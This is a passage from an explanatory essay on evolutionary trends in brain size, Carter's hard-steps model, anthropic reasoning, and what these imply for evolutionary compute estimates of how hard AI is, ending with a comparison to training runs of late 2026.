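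EQ rose in two jumps. The first came when toothed whales arose from archaeocetes, roughly 35 million years ago, and the EQs of the two groups do not overlap. The second came by 15 million years ago, with the origin of the superfamily that contains dolphins, porpoises, belugas and narwhals. Marino and colleagues tested each jump by pooling the specimens and drawing 10,000 random samples from the pool. Differences as large as the first jump came up by chance less than once in 10,000 times, and those as large as the second less than once in 50. Since the second jump, the average for the dolphin superfamily has not changed significantly.

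The first jump in EQ came more from smaller bodies than from larger brains. Average brain mass rose only from 749 to 782 g, while average body mass fell from 1,654 to 207 kg, though each average comes from just five specimens. An eightfold fall in body mass quadruples EQ even if the brain stays the same size. EQ is biased against large animals, so it probably exaggerates the jump. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole jump, however, because Marino and colleagues found the same pattern with an exponent of 0.53, which reduces the effect of body size.

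They then reconstructed ancestral EQs on several family trees and compared increases with decreases. Increases were slightly but not significantly more common than decreases, and were no larger. Within the dolphin superfamily, EQs spread out in both directions. A weak bias could easily go undetected in a sample of this size, but the result is evidence against a strong drive throughout the group. Selection may still have caused the two jumps. The first coincided with the apparent origin of echolocation, which requires an animal to process a great deal of sound.

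### Brain size across mammals

In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) looked for a trend in relative brain size across 1,504 mammal species. They related brain size to body size with a curve instead of the straight line used to calculate EQ. They then estimated how fast relative brain size had changed on each branch of the family tree and added up the changes leading to each species. If species that have changed more also have larger brains for their body size, most of the change must have been upwards.

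Mammals as a whole showed this pattern, but when Venditti and colleagues allowed the trend to differ between orders, they found it only in primates, carnivores and rodents. It was strongest in primates and about half as strong in rodents. These three orders make up about half of the species in the study. The remaining mammals showed no trend, whether analysed separately or together. The rate of change on the branch leading to humans was 23 times the mammalian background rate.

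Brain mass increased on over 80% of primate branches, while body mass increased on under 65%. These percentages add little independent support for a trend, because Venditti and colleagues reconstructed the ancestors with a model that already included it. All of the results also depend on inferring the past from living species. The whale results do agree with the fossils, however, since neither study found a general trend.

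In McShea's terms, relative brain size shows a driven trend within three orders but not across mammals as a whole. This is a problem for the diffusion hypothesis, at least for humans, because their ancestors belonged to the order with the strongest upward bias. Venditti and colleagues trace that bias back over 55 million years and attribute it to natural selection, but they leave open whether it began because large brains brought a new advantage or because an obstacle to growing them was removed. Lineweaver's warning still applies, because an observer who starts from the species with the most unusual brain is likely to find its relatives unusual too.

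Extinction could also affect average brain size. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) cites evidence that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. If this had been true throughout mammalian history, it would have held down the average even where selection within species favoured larger brains. But the threats to mammals today come largely from humans, and Dembitzer and colleagues (2022) found that small-brained mammals were more likely to die out in the Late Quaternary.

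### Evolution with selection switched off

A programmer can rerun the evolution of simulated animals without selection, which no biologist can do with the history of mammals. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) uses a simulated world called Polyworld, whose agents move, eat, mate and attack one another. A neural network controls each agent. It receives an image of the agent's surroundings, and its connections change as the agent learns. The agent's genes determine how many groups of neurons the network has, how densely they connect and how fast they learn. The first agents had nearly the smallest networks possible and would have died out if they had not evolved.

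Yaeger and colleagues ran ten pairs of simulations. In the first run of each pair, agents bred and died according to how they behaved. In the second, births and deaths happened at the same times as in the first, which kept population sizes identical and amounts of mutation similar. But the program randomly chose which agents reproduced and which died, so their behaviour did not affect which genes survived. Each run lasted 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

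They measured the complexity of each network's activity with the formula

*C*(*X*) = *H*(*X*) − Σ *H*(*xᵢ* | *X* − *xᵢ*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy, or variety, of the whole network's activity. Each term in the sum is the variety that remains in one neuron's activity once we know what all the others are doing. If the neurons act independently, the two parts of the formula cancel and complexity is zero. If every neuron copies the others, complexity is no greater than the variety of a single neuron. High complexity requires neurons that do different things but still affect one another.

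For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it. It then levelled off in the runs with selection, and the runs without selection overtook them at around step 7,000. From about step 8,000 to the end, complexity was significantly higher without selection, at about 0.33 compared with 0.275. The test was lenient, because Yaeger and colleagues used a one-sided threshold for differences in both directions. Three of the ten runs with selection had a second rise after step 20,000, apparently because better behaviour had spread through the population.

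Yaeger and colleagues argue that complexity plateaued because the agents had found a "good enough" way of life. Most changes to their brains would then have been harmful, so selection kept complexity where it was. Without selection, complexity rose until random mutation had switched on about half of the bits in the genome. The figure of 0.33 therefore reflects how Polyworld encodes brains, and drift in real animals need not settle above the level that selection favours.

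Yaeger and colleagues conclude that evolution within a species is always driven, though not always in the same direction. Unlike McShea, they use "driven" to mean only that selection is acting. If many species each settled at its own "good enough" level, the trend across all of them could still be passive. Yaeger and colleagues accept that Gould may be right on that larger scale, which they cannot test because their simulation has, in effect, only one species.

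The simulations also show that neural complexity is not the same as intelligence. The extra complexity in the runs without selection did not help the agents, because their survival did not depend on their behaviour. In preliminary experiments, Yaeger and colleagues selected directly for complexity and reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the other runs. The agents that evolved spun in place, probably because spinning gave them a constantly changing view. In Polyworld, selection for survival raised complexity quickly when agents needed better behaviour, then stopped raising it. Yaeger and colleagues expected a richer environment to raise it further, but had not tested this.

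### Problem-solving and human-like intelligence

Dornhaus gives a similar account of real animals. Evolution does not favour endless increases in intelligence, because brains and learning have disadvantages. A cactus bee that feeds from a single species of cactus is born knowing how to find and handle its flowers. A bumblebee can learn to feed from almost any flower, but it wastes time and makes mistakes while it learns. Learning is an advantage only when the best behaviour changes too much for instinct to match but is predictable enough to be worth learning. Many animals live in such conditions, and problem-solving has evolved repeatedly.

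Human-like intelligence, with its open-ended language and abstract thought, has evolved only once on Earth. Diffusion might eventually produce it if it were just a high score on the same scale as other animals' abilities. But technology may require several unusual traits at once. Lineweaver points out that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope. They could hardly build one without hands. If a lineage in the random-walk example had to pass 100 on two independent scales, the chance that any of the 1,000 would do so after 1,600 steps is only about 1 in 7. The chance is higher if the two traits tend to evolve together, as intelligence and tool use may.

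Dornhaus doubts that ordinary selection for survival and reproduction explains why humans became so much more intelligent than other animals, and suggests sexual selection instead. On this view, the human brain is like a peacock's tail, an exaggerated trait that evolved because it impressed potential mates, and comparable brains may be rare on other planets. Dornhaus favors this explanation mainly because the alternatives seem inadequate, and calls it only perhaps the most plausible. Sexual selection among human ancestors could account for the final acceleration in brain growth, but not for the tens of millions of years of earlier growth that Venditti and colleagues found in primates.

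## What do these trends imply for hard steps and for estimates of how hard AI is?

Diffusion and selection both build up intelligence through many small changes. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence depends instead on a few events, now called hard steps, which are so improbable that they never happen on most planets. If Carter was right, nobody should have expected intelligence to evolve on Earth, and its evolution here is weak evidence about how hard it is to build.

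### Carter's argument

Carter noticed that humans evolved when Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, which is surprisingly close to the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, humans would probably have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it typically took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an unlikely coincidence, because stars and brains develop by unrelated processes. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most planets would then never produce intelligent life, and where it did appear, it would have to do so before the star died, and probably fairly late.

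In Carter's model, a hard step has the same small chance of happening every year, and its average waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order and that the planet is habitable for a time *T*. Among the few planets where every step succeeds, the chance that the last one has happened by time *t* is

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

On average, the last step then happens *T*/(*n* + 1) before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The average gap between steps is also *T*/(*n* + 1), however much the steps differ in difficulty.

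*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) explains this with an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. Three of the locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare successes, each of the three takes roughly a quarter of an hour, so we cannot tell from the times which lock was hardest.

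Carter first suggested only one or two hard steps, because he expected Earth to stay habitable for billions more years. Later models put the remaining time at about 1 billion years. If the whole habitable period is 5.5 billion years, then 5.5/(*n* + 1) = 1, which makes *n* about 4 or 5. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites published estimates of four and of five or six, and an analysis that could not exclude twelve. The method is imprecise because it relies on a single number. A remaining time of 1 billion years is only a little over twice as probable with five hard steps as with one.

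### Hard steps and diffusion

A hard step is a single rare event that lasts, whereas diffusion consists of common changes that later ones can reverse. In the random walk, quadrupling the time from 1,600 to 6,400 steps raised the expected number of lineages above 200 about 20,000-fold. Quadrupling the time makes a single hard step only about four times as likely, so matching that increase would take about seven hard steps in sequence. The late appearance of intelligence therefore fits diffusion towards a distant threshold as well as it fits hard steps.

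The two processes can also work together. Knoll and Bambach (2000), in *Directionality in the history of life*, who cite McShea's work on trends, divide evolution into six stages:

- the origin of life, up to the last common ancestor of everything alive today
- the diversification of bacteria and archaea
- eukaryotic cells, the complex cells that make up animals and plants
- many-celled organisms
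- life on land
- technological intelligence

Within each stage, life spreads out between a lower limit of complexity, Gould's "left wall", and an upper limit, a "right wall". Each new stage makes new ways of living possible. If getting past an upper limit takes a rare event, the history of life consists of periods of diffusion separated by hard steps.

Knoll and Bambach think the order of the stages follows from how ecosystems work, and that life elsewhere may have followed it to some extent. They do not call these breakthroughs improbable, but their upper limits do suggest a test. Under pure diffusion the maximum keeps rising, whereas under an upper limit it levels off until something removes the limit. The relative brain size of toothed whales rose in jumps and then levelled off, but a change in what selection favoured could produce the same pattern.

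### How rare would intelligence be?

The remaining time gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps, but not of how improbable they were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate their improbability from the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They first assumed that each transition's average waiting time was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates.

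The model initially gave an 18% probability that intelligence had a better than 1% chance of evolving while Earth was habitable. Updating on the dates of the transitions lowered that probability to 0.03%. Some of the transitions took a billion years or more, which is evidence against short waiting times. But the dates can't be evidence against very long waiting times, because nobody would be here to observe the dates unless every transition had happened in time.

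Much of the result therefore comes from the starting assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their upper limit on waiting times is arbitrary. With three transitions, they would have to lower it to about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence had a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They consider a limit that low unreasonable, but nobody knows enough about the origin of life or of eukaryotes to know what the limit should be. The dates are compatible with intelligence being extraordinarily rare but do not establish that it is.

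### Did the environment cause the delays?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps. Each transition may instead have had to wait for suitable conditions and then happened fairly quickly. For example, early Earth had too little oxygen for animals. On this view, humans arrived late because Earth became habitable for them late. Carter had assumed that evolution faced no such delays.

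Mills and colleagues also question whether events that seem to have happened only once were improbable. The first organisms to make a breakthrough may have outcompeted later ones or destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Other lineages may have made the same breakthrough and died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, but scientists know of only three photosynthetic species. If they had lived and died out over 540 million years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a separate case.

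Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias that environmental conditions might have delayed any one transition, but that this does not explain the overall timing. The major transitions are spaced fairly evenly, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict both facts, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Even with only one hard step, Carter's formula would apply to the time left after subtracting the environmental delays.

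The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Hard steps have equal gaps on average, but the gaps should vary widely, like those between random points on a line. With five steps in 5.5 billion years, the shortest of the six intervals should typically be about 150 million years and the longest over 2 billion. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates, with gaps that all last at least 500 million years. Under Carter's model, intervals that regular would occur only about one time in 50. The regularity may come partly from how the candidates were chosen, since some researchers have used even spacing as a criterion.

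Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. In the final version of their paper, from early 2025, they predict that signs of technology will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Hanson objects that the universe appears empty, and estimates that civilisations visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies. If there were no hard steps in the past, something else must stop nearly all civilisations from spreading.

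### What our own existence can show

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that human-level AI must be feasible because blind evolution produced human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out an observation selection effect in this argument. Everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, whether it evolves on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000.

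In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. Observers can exist without sonar, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. The presence of intelligence is not the same kind of evidence, because observers have to be intelligent.

How much our existence shows about how likely intelligence was to evolve depends on a philosophical dispute, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

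- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists. All the people created after heads are in the first ten rooms, compared with only 1% of those created after tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.
- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely. Learning the number cancels this advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

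If the group of observers consists of evolved intelligent beings, SSA makes the existence of human intelligence uninformative. SIA strongly favours intelligence being common, because more observers would then exist. SIA would reverse the result of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, as they acknowledge. But if there is any prior chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, SIA also makes this certain. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to rely on the details of evolutionary history.

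### Octopuses and crows

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, so intelligence in other lineages is better evidence of how hard it is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

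Shulman considers three explanations. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of crows or octopuses and that of humans. Or their shared ancestor may have had an unusually good kind of nervous system that only extraordinary luck could produce. Eyes show how such an inheritance might work, because animals with very different eyes build them with some of the same ancient genes.

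The existence of clever animals such as crows and octopuses doesn't show that evolution generally favours intelligence, because many lineages changing independently and at random would also produce several. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities, suggests that evolution can get from an early nervous system to crow-level intelligence, whether the trend is passive or driven.

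Suppose that there were five hard steps in 4.5 billion years and that the last one has just happened. The chance that another fell within the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated is about 1 in 200. A single hard step in that period remains possible, but a series of them is very unlikely.

### Repeating evolution on a computer

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, simulating its evolution might take an impractical amount of computation. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10^24 neurons, and raised the figure to 10^25 to allow for all other animals. They considered models of a neuron ranging from crude to detailed, and calculated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, though the lower figure should be about 10^34 given their inputs. The fastest supercomputer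 at the time reached 10^16.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra multiplied three rough figures:

- about 10^21 animals alive at any one time
- about 10^4 operations per second for each animal, roughly the figure for a nematode worm
- about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons

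The product, 10^41 operations, is the report's evolutionary anchor. It is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates. Over a year, their published range equals 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations. Cotra gave the anchor only 10% weight in the final forecast, but some readers treated it as an upper limit on the computation that AI could require.

In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) objects that the estimate includes the computation done by brains but omits the computation needed to simulate their environment. A simulated animal needs something to see, eat and run away from. Cotra had discussed this additional computation and thought it would probably be less than the brains required.

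*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collects estimates of the computation needed to simulate the environment, which Cotra's anchor omits. Some add a negligible amount, while simulating every molecule on Earth would raise the total to 10^60 operations. The environment changes the total substantially only if it takes at least as much computation as the brains. Cotra's figure for the brains is 10^25 operations per second, or about 20 billion for every square metre of the planet. That could be enough to simulate a fairly detailed world, unless intelligence depends on physics at a very fine scale. The paper also uses the sunlight that reaches Earth and the energy efficiency of the human body to estimate an upper limit of 2 × 10^40 operations, slightly below Cotra's anchor.

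### Two corrections to the anchor

Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, so engineers could save computation by selecting for intelligence directly. They thought this might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. But they warn that if intelligence evolved on Earth only by luck, engineers might have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets before it evolved again.

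Shulman and Bostrom do not cite McShea or connect these corrections with passive and driven trends. That connection is an inference from the two bodies of work, but it helps show when each correction matters. In the random walk, 1,000 unbiased lineages need roughly 3,500 steps each, or 3.5 million in total, before one is likely to have passed 200. A single lineage with a 55% chance of moving up at each step typically gets there in about 2,000 steps, so even this weak bias reduces the total number of steps more than a thousandfold.

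| How intelligence arose on Earth | Saving from selecting for it directly | Runs of evolution needed without that saving |
|---|---|---|
| A strong drive in most lineages | Smaller | About one |
| Diffusion to a nearby threshold | Large | About one |
| Diffusion to a distant threshold | Large | Many |
| A hard step after the first neurons | Small, unless engineers can design the step themselves | Many |

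Hard steps before the first neurons do not affect Cotra's anchor, because engineers who already have computers do not need to repeat the origin of life or of eukaryotes. So the tiny probabilities that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate cannot simply be turned into a multiple of the anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a correction for luck of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to as much as 10^47.

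The evidence on brain size suggests the saving could be large. The upward trend in mammals is confined to a few orders, and nematodes, which account for most of Cotra's estimate, have stayed very simple. Engineers would still have to select for useful behaviour, because selecting for neural complexity in Polyworld produced agents that spun in place. The size of the correction for luck is much less certain, because nobody knows how far human intelligence is from the abilities of other animals.

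### The models of late 2026

The largest training run in Epoch AI's public summary, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is about 200 trillion times less than Cotra's anchor and 600 billion times less than the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The strongest models of late 2026 may have used more, since Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows about fivefold a year. That growth has not been smooth. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of ever larger training runs. Even a run 100 times larger than Grok 4's would be about 2 trillion times smaller than Cotra's anchor.

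In November 2026, Epoch AI tested two of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work (*Our latest work*). Such models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of Cotra's report, finds that the report's forecast of human-level AI around the 2050s no longer seems plausible, although its assumption that larger models would be more capable has held up well.

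For engineering, this largely settles that AI can reach a high level without anything like the computation evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom could only guess at the savings, which have turned out to be enormous, at least for the abilities these models have.

The models are much weaker evidence about evolution. They learned largely from text that humans wrote, so they did not have to rediscover what human intelligence had already produced. Their designers also chose the networks and the training methods, and borrowed the basic idea of a neural network from brains. If the first neurons evolved through extraordinary luck, the models have benefited from that luck too. Their success does count against the idea that workable designs for intelligence are extremely rare, but blind evolution may still almost never reach a design that engineers can find with human data.
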